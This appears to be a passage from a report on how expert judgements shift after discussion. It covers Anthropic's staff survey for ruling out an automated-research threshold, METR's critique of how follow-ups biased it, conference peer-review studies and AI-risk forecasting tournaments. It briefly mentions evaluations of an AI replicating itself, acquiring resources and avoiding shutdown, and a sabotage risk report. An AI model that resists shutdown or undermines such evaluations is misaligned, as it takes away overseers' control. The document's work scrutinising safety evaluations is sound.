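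Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers would be too many. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company. Because it had set no number, nobody can say what it would have decided if the original five yes answers out of 16 had stood.

### How five answers became none

Eleven of the 16 respondents first said the replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views.

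According to the system card, each of the five had either been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not say how many belonged to each group. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16 participants believing the model could become a drop-in replacement, though the card also includes the original split of 11, 3 and 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risk from all the company's models, gives only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It refers readers to the system card for details, but someone who read only the report would think all 16 had agreed from the start. The report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because the model's abilities were limited.

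In the system card, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross it. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, in line with the written argument required for a model at the threshold. The company already met the security standard, so a different survey count might not have changed much in practice.

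### METR's objections

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the *Risk Report* that relied on the survey. Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and some details of the follow-up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several ways the survey could have made the model look less capable than staff believed.

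It pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, so following up with only this group could have biased the result.

METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after being contacted. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who did not think the threshold was met. METR (2026) wrote in its public summary of the review that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it wrote a second version of its review without this objection.

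A larger problem was the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 45 percent, and would be seriously worried about the model, would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent and were hardly worried. Even if every answer was accurate and unrevised, the survey could not support the claim that the risk was very low.

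The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and its introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. A label in the table with the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people what the survey was for, but thought that the title and introduction might make reassuring answers somewhat more likely. The label might also lead employees to understate what the model could do.

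METR rated each issue by how much it mattered for the *Risk Report*'s conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

| Problem with the survey | METR's rating | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50 percent | Significant | Add an option such as "less than 1 percent", or accept any percentage |
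| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Say what access people had to the model and for how long; report other indicators as well |
| One missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Report the missing answer separately |
| Follow-up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | No specific change |
| Title, opening and table label hinted at an answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
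| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people |

The second row draws on METR's own experiments on developer productivity, which made METR sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work. METR especially doubted that employees who had not spent much time with a model could judge what it might do with better tooling.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the *Risk Report*.

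METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and that several of METR's findings are unflattering to the company.

METR's remaining objections are to using this ability as a proxy for risk. A model could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR also thought that Anthropic should have argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. An employee could therefore sincerely answer no to the survey question and still think the model unsafe.

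### Why the five may have changed their answers

Anthropic attributed the changes to staff understanding the question differently or reconsidering their answers. Pressure is a third possible reason, and more than one may have contributed.

The question was easy to misread. Respondents had to imagine a better-equipped version of the model up to three months in the future and decide whether it was more likely than not to match a junior colleague. The system card says in one place that the question was about an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and in another that it was about such a researcher in the respondent's own domain. Someone whose domain consists of short, well-defined tasks might honestly answer yes to one version and no to the other. If so, the follow-up corrected her answer to match what she already believed.

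The best evidence for misreading is that several of the five seemed to contradict themselves. An employee who thinks the model cannot manage a week-long task even with help should not expect it to replace a researcher whose job includes such tasks. But the contradiction does not show which answer was the mistake, since she may have thought carefully about the replacement question and ticked the wrong box on the other. Anthropic also wrote of "several" of the five, so at least one person may have answered consistently.

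It is also plausible that people really changed their minds. Someone might have answered yes soon after the model did something impressive, then remembered times when it got lost in a large codebase. A follow-up message could have prompted her to think again or given her new information, such as the exact definition of the threshold. It could also have led her to think that most colleagues had answered differently. If she lowered her estimate for that reason, the influence would have been informational. If Anthropic had asked the other 11 to answer again, we would at least know how often people changed their answers without being singled out.

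Pressure, by contrast, would have been normative influence. Anthropic could contact the five because it knew who had given which answer, so even their first answers were stated judgements rather than private ones. An employee messaged directly about an inconvenient answer might have withdrawn the answer to avoid seeming careless or obstructive, while still believing it.

Some facts count against this explanation. Anthropic published the original answers, which a company determined to hide disagreement would not have done. It also said publicly that a model might soon cross the threshold, so an employee who thought this model already had held a view close to the official one. METR's reading of the summaries also counts against the explanation, though a summary of a conversation would probably not show whether someone felt uncomfortable.

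Misreading probably explains some of the changes, and there is no evidence of pressure. The proportions are unknown, because an employee who had misread the question and one who had given in to pressure could both have told Anthropic, "I was thinking of something else." The person who never directly answered may not have changed their view, even though Anthropic's count changed.

### Why checking only the yes answers biases the count

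Checking only the yes answers would tend to make the count too low, even if nobody felt any pressure and every follow-up revealed exactly what the person believed. This is because it corrects mistaken yes answers but not mistaken no answers.

In a hypothetical group of 16 people, 3 think that a model meets the threshold and 13 do not. Each person has a 15 percent chance of giving an answer that doesn't match their view, because they misread the question or tick the wrong box. On average, 2.55 of the 3 who think the model meets the threshold will say yes, and so will 1.95 of the other 13.

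| Average number counted as yes | First answers | After checking only the yes answers | After checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who truly think the threshold met | 2.55 | 2.55 | 3 |
| People who do not | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.55 | 3 |

Checking only the yes answers removes all 1.95 mistaken ones. However, 0.45 believers on average said no by mistake, and nobody goes back to them. More generally, if T people out of N truly think the threshold met and each person answers wrongly with probability e, the expected counts are

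first answers: T(1 − e) + (N − T)e

after checking only the yes answers: T(1 − e)

after checking everyone: T.

In this example, the one-sided check still brings the count closer to the truth, moving it from 1.5 too high to 0.45 too low. With these assumptions, the one-sided check gives the more accurate average whenever fewer than a third of the group are true believers. Checking the five was therefore a reasonable way for Anthropic to remove errors. But the remaining errors all make the model look less capable, and those are the errors a company should worry about most if it wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

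The bias is also too small to explain a count of zero by itself if there were several true believers. With a 15 percent error rate and independent errors, three believers would all say no by mistake about 1 time in 300, while a single believer would be missed 15 percent of the time. A count of zero after one-sided checking is therefore fairly good evidence against three or more believers, but weaker evidence that there were none.

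Anthropic's own account implies a higher error rate. If none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, then 5 of them, or 31 percent, first gave an answer that did not reflect their considered view. At that rate, the chance of missing all three of three believers rises to about 3 percent, and the chance of missing a single believer rises to 31 percent. The true risk may be lower, because the mistakes Anthropic described could have gone mostly one way, with people imagining an easier threshold and so being more likely to say yes. But anyone who imagined a harder threshold, perhaps matching a researcher who never needs supervision, would wrongly say no, and Anthropic's follow-up would not have found them.

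Pressure would add to the bias. If half of the believers who received a message gave in to it, the average count in the example would fall from 2.55 to about 1.3, less than half the true number.

Anthropic could have avoided the one-sidedness by sending the same message to the other 11 people. It could also have contacted everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent, in either direction. That would have included any employee who reported a very large productivity gain from Opus 4.6 but said the model could not replace a junior researcher. Estimates of the gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Such an employee might have had a good explanation, since a tool can make someone much faster without being able to work alone.

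### What changed in later assessments

Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it assessed later in 2026, but did not follow up on the answers. According to the model's system card, 1 of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and 4 thought it had a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

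The headline result for Opus 4.6 was 0 of 16, recorded after follow-up, while the result for Mythos Preview was at most 5 of 18 (28 percent), from a survey with no follow-up. Before follow-up, the Opus 4.6 result was 5 of 16 (31 percent). Neither Opus 4.6 result can be used to establish whether staff opinion changed between the surveys, because the samples were small and the respondents and wording may have differed. But opinion appears to have changed only if the result from after the follow-up is used, which is a good reason to publish answers from both before and after any follow-up.

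Anthropic described the new results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and he thought they did not. His objection seems right, because the survey hardly rules this out if one person in 18 thinks the model can already do the job.

By then the survey mattered less to the decision. Anthropic had changed its rules, and a model now met the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short, mainly on the grounds that staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The officer responsible for applying the safety rules based this judgement on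 interactions with employees and on observing research at the company.

Conversation with staff may therefore have influenced the decision on Mythos Preview more than the earlier one on Opus 4.6, but outsiders know less about it. They have 16 first answers for Opus 4.6 and a rough account of what happened to five of them, but they don't know whom the officer spoke to about Mythos Preview, what those people thought beforehand, or whether any of them disagreed. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this kind of judgement is hard to explain to others, and published examples of the model's mistakes to help.

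Anthropic did recognise the problem of one-sided checking in another part of the same assessment. Some employees had claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. It noted that following up only on positive claims had introduced some selection bias. Nobody had looked in the same way for contributions that staff had underestimated or missed.

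In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the automated-research threshold either and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. Anthropic has also begun to report test scores for this kind of substitution. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. Such scores may reduce the company's dependence on staff opinion, but someone still has to decide what score would be too high. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind survey their staff similarly.

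## Ratings revised after discussion by machine-learning researchers and software engineers

Machine-learning conferences have recorded tens of thousands of ratings that experts gave before and after hearing from others, a much larger body of evidence than Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. These experts were rating research papers, not dangerous models, though some of them presumably work at frontier developers.

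The main machine-learning conferences, including ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, review papers in broadly similar ways. Typically, three to five reviewers read a paper, and each submits a written review and an overall score before seeing anyone else's. The authors then reply. Reviewers read the reply and one another's reviews, discuss the paper in writing online, and may change their scores. An area chair, whose role resembles a journal editor's, oversees the discussion and helps decide whether to accept the paper.

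This procedure records independent first opinions, which few workplaces do. However, the first scores are still stated judgements rather than private ones, because reviewers know that the area chair and fellow reviewers will read them. Reviewers also see their colleagues' opinions at about the same time as the authors' reply, so it is hard to tell which changed a score.

### Who speaks first

If a group tends to follow whoever speaks first, the result of a launch review could depend on who opens the meeting. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested for this effect at ICML 2020 in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and whose reviewers disagreed, and randomly split the papers into two groups. For 755 papers, the organisers emailed the most favourable reviewer with a request to open the discussion,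 then asked the least favourable reviewer to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They contacted both reviewers in each group to try to keep the participants the same and change only the speaking order. They did not tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Unfavourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions opened by the most favourable reviewer | 53% | 9% |
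| Discussions opened by the least favourable reviewer | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average first score, from 1 to 6 | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Average change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average change in all reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that the reviewer who opened a discussion influenced the decision. Such influence would have raised the acceptance rate when a paper's supporter was asked to speak first, but the rate was slightly lower, with a difference of −4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −8 to +1).

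The interval makes it unlikely that the request to a supporter raised acceptance by more than about 1 point. But many reviewers ignored the request. It raised the share of discussions opened by the most favourable reviewer by 44 points and lowered the share opened by the least favourable by the same amount, so in effect it swapped the opener on 44 percent of papers. If the request affected acceptance only by changing who opened, the effect of an actual swap is roughly

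−4 / 0.44 ≈ −9 percentage points,

with an interval from about −18 to +2. A supporter who speaks first therefore probably adds no more than a couple of points to a paper's chances. The data leave more room for an effect in the opposite direction. Openers tended to move towards the group's average, and a critic who begins by softening her view might make the others more favourable too. Stelmakh and colleagues considered this possibility, but the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant.

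The same may not hold in a company meeting. The ICML reviewers had already written down their opinions and could read everyone else's, so the opening message probably told them little new. People who arrive at a meeting without a written view may be easier to sway. The experimenters also assigned who would open each discussion, whereas in many meetings the most senior or most assertive person speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Weisband (1992) in which randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than people who chose to speak first.

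In the trial, the spread of scores on each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average hardly moved. The averaging model predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not rule out group polarization, because increases for well-liked papers could have cancelled out decreases for disliked ones. The researchers had also chosen papers on which reviewers disagreed, and the reviewers of these papers often had no strong shared leaning for discussion to reinforce.

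### Whether reviewers cling to their first score

Most reviewers do not change their scores after authors reply. Scores changed in 9.8 percent of reviews at NeurIPS 2016 and 13 percent at ACL 2018, a conference on computational linguistics. One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, for *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. Each reviewed the same invented paper during a one-to-one video call. Half saw its main result as an animated graph, and the other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and invited them to revise their scores.

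Reviewers who first saw the frozen graph gave the paper an average of 5.52 out of 10 and later raised this to 5.91, while those who saw the animation from the start gave it 6.04. The first group also raised its score for the quality of the paper's evidence from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, compared with 2.35 in the second group. These revisions closed about three-quarters of the gap in overall scores and all of the gap in evidence scores. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

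The result for the evidence score is more convincing than the result for the overall score. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the comparison group had given a higher score than one who began with the frozen graph, counting ties as half, so 50 percent means no difference. For the overall score, the probability was 59 percent before the correction and 50 percent afterwards. The interval for the later figure, 40 to 61 percent, still includes 59, so the overall scores alone do not rule out substantial anchoring. For the evidence score, the probability fell from 64 to 49 percent, with an interval from 38 to 59 percent, which excludes the original 64.

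Only 28 percent of the reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score. This suggests that an unchanged score is weak evidence of stubbornness, since a person may take new information seriously and still not think it justifies changing the score by a whole point.

The correction was also unusually easy to accept. Nobody had to admit an error, because a technical fault was to blame, and no colleagues were watching. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out these social pressures, and noted that reviewers might defend their first position more if others could see it. An evaluator who has told a meeting that a model is safe may find it harder to change her judgement, even when the new evidence is just as clear.

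### Score changes at ICLR

More recent conference data cover far more people but are weaker evidence about causes. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues saved the first scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 before the website overwrote them, which gave them more than 73,000 pairs of scores from before and after the authors' replies and the discussion. Reviewers left 81 percent of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75 percent in 2025. Nearly all the changes were upward. In 2025, 10,728 scores rose and 640 fell.

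Even these limited changes in ratings affected which papers ranked highest. ICLR accepts roughly 30 percent of submissions, and nearly 20 percent of the papers in the top 30 percent before the discussion were no longer there afterwards. When many cases lie close to a threshold, discussion can change a lot of decisions even if most people keep their ratings.

The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper also shrank, by 10 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025. For papers chosen for oral presentation, the highest category, it shrank by 41 and 48 percent, compared with 7 and 6 percent for rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers influence each other more on the best papers. But selection could explain much of this difference, because ICLR chooses the oral papers after the discussion. When a paper's only sceptical reviewer raises their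 score, the gap narrows and the paper is more likely to be chosen.

*Paper Copilot* (2025) found that consensus among ICLR 2025 reviewers dropped sharply when the discussion opened, as they debated the authors' replies, and recovered towards the end. A company that polled its staff midway through a review might therefore find more disagreement than at the beginning or the end.

The strongest predictor of whether a reviewer changed her score was her initial score, followed by the average of her co-reviewers' initial scores. Low scorers tended to move up, especially if their colleagues had given high scores, and high scorers were more likely to move down if their colleagues had given low ones. The reviewers may have influenced each other, but a reviewer with an unusually low score may also have misread the paper, and the authors' reply could have corrected her whatever her colleagues thought.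 Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who could not see other reviews, and they describe their results as correlational.

Other evidence makes it likely that reviewers have some influence on each other. Many of the ICLR changes came within an hour of the reviews becoming visible, when few authors would have had time to write a careful reply. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), reviewers saw scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers. The reviewers then changed their own scores 47 percent of the time, according to *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024). The made-up scores contained no information about the work under review, so these changes could not have come from better evidence.

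Prompting reviewers to revisit their own reviews seems to have less effect. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. These reviewers did not change their scores more than reviewers who received no feedback.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that people lowered high scores 64 percent of the time but raised low ones only 24 percent of the time, whereas scores at ICLR mostly rose. This is plausibly because ICLR reviewers heard from authors who wanted a higher score. The authors could also supply new evidence, so many of the increases were probably justified. In a launch review, the team that built the model may play the same role as the authors. If that team answers every objection and nobody is assigned to challenge its reassurances, the discussion could lower estimates of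 risk even if everyone argues honestly.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

People can agree after a discussion without having found the right answer. Researchers can test whether discussion helps people find it by giving the same case to separate panels that never speak to each other. If it does help, the panels should agree with each other more after their discussions than before.

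Studies of whether discussion brings separate groups of reviewers closer to agreement have had discouraging results. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before. Rastogi and colleagues summarise three studies of grant applications with a worse result: panels agreed with one another less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. None of these studies involved machine-learning researchers, but the result does not seem peculiar to medicine or grants.

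The finding is more troubling than it may first appear, because simply averaging the members' scores should have made the panels agree more. Suppose that q is the variance in the true quality of the cases, e is the variance of one reviewer's error, and each panel has n members whose errors are independent. The expected correlations are

two individuals before discussion: q / (q + e)

two panels that average their members' scores: q / (q + e/n)

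two panels that also pick up an error in discussion: q / (q + e/n + s),

where s is the variance of the error that the discussion gives to the whole panel. With q = 1, e = 2 and four reviewers on each panel, two individuals' scores have a correlation of 0.33, and averaging should raise the correlation between panels to 0.67. If it stays at 0.33 instead, s must be 1.5. In other words, the discussion has added as much error as averaging removed. The panel would have done better to average its first scores and go home.

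A company with a single review panel could not detect this error, because it would see only that the panel's members disagreed at first and agreed by the end, which looks like progress. Comparing two panels would reveal some of the problem, but not any error they shared.

Part of the added error may come from how panels use the rating scale. Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussing what scores should mean influenced how much grant scores varied within and between panels. One panel may reserve the top score for flawless work while another is more generous, even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, among 50,289 ICLR papers, those with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic, with an eightfold difference in the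 most extreme comparison. These differences do not show which topics were treated more fairly, but they do mean that the same score can lead to different decisions. Two safety teams that both call a model "medium risk" may likewise mean different things by it.

Discussion does not always produce much agreement, even within a panel. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) examined proposals to use the ALMA telescope. After discussion, if one reviewer placed a proposal in the top tenth, another reviewer on the panel did the same 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Narrower disagreement does not necessarily change the outcome either. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion changes whether a proposal falls above or below the funding line in only 10 to 13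 percent of cases.

### Software engineers' estimates

Engineers tend to be too optimistic when they estimate how long a project will take. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen found in a review that 70 to 80 percent of software projects overran their estimates, and that projects took on average 30 to 40 percent more effort than planned. Researchers therefore know in which direction first estimates tend to be wrong, which they don't know for first judgements in peer review.

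In an experiment reported in *Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003), 20 software professionals estimated the effort for a project individually, then discussed their estimates in five groups that combined people with different backgrounds. The discussions followed no set procedure. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) concluded from the experiment that such discussion can reduce over-optimism. An average of optimistic estimates is still optimistic, so the groups must have done more than average their members' estimates.

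One likely reason is that colleagues remember different tasks. A developer may forget the time needed to train users, and someone who has worked with those users may remind her. Adding a forgotten task almost always increases an estimate, so discussion makes it less optimistic. Sharing ways a model might cause harm should similarly raise estimates of risk. But staff in a launch review also share reasons for reassurance, such as safeguards and failed attempts to misuse the model, so it is harder to predict whether discussion will raise or lower their estimates overall.

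Group polarization depends on a leaning that the group can recognise, which may explain why optimistic people in the experiment became less optimistic by talking, rather than more. A person who estimates 1,000 hours for a job that will take 1,400 may not think of herself as optimistic.

The evidence is limited because only five groups took part, and they all estimated the same project. Later studies have also tested structured methods such as planning poker, in which engineers reveal their estimates at the same time, but success with those methods would not show that free discussion works. More accurate estimates would not in themselves correct engineers' overconfidence either. Jørgensen and Moløkken note that when engineers give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the right figure, the range is usually much too narrow. A safety team could likewise correct its central estimate of a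 risk and still be overconfident.

### What carries over to safety judgements

After technical experts discuss their ratings, their scores tend to converge, though many do not change at all, and agreement within a group is poor evidence of accuracy. These findings on how experts treat evidence and one another's ratings are the most likely to apply to developer staff, who similarly read a long technical file in a launch review, form a view and compare it with their colleagues'.

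The social conditions differ much more. Reviewers often do not know who their co-reviewers are, which protects them from some of the pressure that employees face. Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of this anonymity at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence by randomly assigning papers and reviewers to discussions with or without names. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's first score 50 percent of the time when reviewers could see names and 40 percent when they could not. For junior reviewers, the figures were 25 and 29 percent.

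The official who made the decision could see the names in both conditions, so the difference probably arose in the discussion. The difference is modest, and part of it may reflect the slightly larger share of senior reviewers among those who could see names. Juniors posted about as often in both conditions, which suggests that seeing names did not discourage them from posting. But a senior colleague at a developer might have a say over a junior's salary or next project, which a senior reviewer at a conference usually does not.

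Reviewers can face much stronger pressure when people with a stake in the result learn their names. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how someone exploited a flaw in the review website and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, which left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. They froze the discussion, assigned new area chairs and, according to ICLR's response, restored the reviews and scores from the start of the discussion. They could do this because the website had kept the earlier versions, whereas a company that records only the conclusion of a safety meeting has no earlier judgements to restore.

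Unlike developer staff, who have a stake in the launch, conference reviewers usually gain nothing from accepting a stranger's paper and may never deal with its authors again. Conference review can also tolerate more errors, because a wrongly rejected paper can be submitted elsewhere, while a company cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

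## Discussions of AI risk among experts who disagree

A few studies have asked informed people to discuss the dangers of AI, and most also asked them for numerical estimates. The participants were mostly forecasters, academics and safety researchers, and few are known to have worked at AI developers. The two most ambitious projects brought together people who disagreed strongly, and their estimates hardly changed after months of argument.

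### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 were experts. The experts' fields ranged from AI to biology. Some were AI researchers at industrial laboratories, but the organisers' description does not give the number.

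The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group (superforecasters or experts), then worked in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had an incentive to listen as well as to argue.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe killing roughly 800 million people or more, the medians were 12 percent for experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was largest for AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*,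 the institute's report on a follow-up project, that neither group persuaded the other much.

Some readers thought the participants had not engaged enough for the result to mean much. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that team discussion dwindled as the tournament went on.

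### The adversarial collaboration

The follow-up tested this objection by giving fewer people more time. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

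The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers began their search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The report uses aliases and doesn't show how many participants worked at AI developers, though an expert from DeepMind answered questions in one of the seminars for the sceptics.

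Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried.

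Not all of that change should be attributed to the discussion, because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because people were now taking the risk more seriously or were more likely to regulate it. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, a fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe of the kind defined, and the sixth gave no reason. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the news.

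Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The group's mean estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, although its median rose.

The averaging models described earlier fit these results badly. If all 22 people had moved halfway from their first estimate to the overall mean, the sceptics' mean would have risen to about 7.5 percent and the concerned group's would have fallen from 28.4 to 21.4 percent. The concerned group's actual final mean was close to this, at 23.8 percent, but the sceptics behaved as though they gave the other side's estimates almost no weight.

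The two sides probably don't disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the ones the other side had written for itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and repeating an argument is only weak evidence of understanding it. But the lists are enough to reject the complaint that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern.

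Academics who take part in adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to keep their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of participants said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their estimates the most. The two groups and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each, they gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. The estimate if it did not happen then follows from

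P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C),

where U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI and C is the crux event. In one of the report's illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25 percent, gives the event a 20 percent chance, and would drop to 6.2 percent if it happened. She must then rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the standards of the study this is a good crux, yet the likelier answer moves her by less than five points.

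One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. For a typical pair, one from each side, the answer was expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. The reduction is small, but it suggests that both groups would accept evidence from tests of dangerous abilities, which developer staff already discuss in threshold reviews.

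Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, even though people argue about them a great deal.

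The longer-term forecasts show more clearly where the groups parted.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
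| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and were almost equally pessimistic about the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about how soon things would go wrong and whether society would respond in time.

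People who disagree about the probability of a harm can still agree about what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another participant thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Two evaluators at a developer could likewise disagree widely about how dangerous a model is and still both want to hold it back, if both their estimates were above the level of risk they would accept.

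### A written exchange among 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study lists the type of employer for 227 members, nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. This is a firmer count than the forecasting projects provide, but nine people are too few to show much about developer staff.

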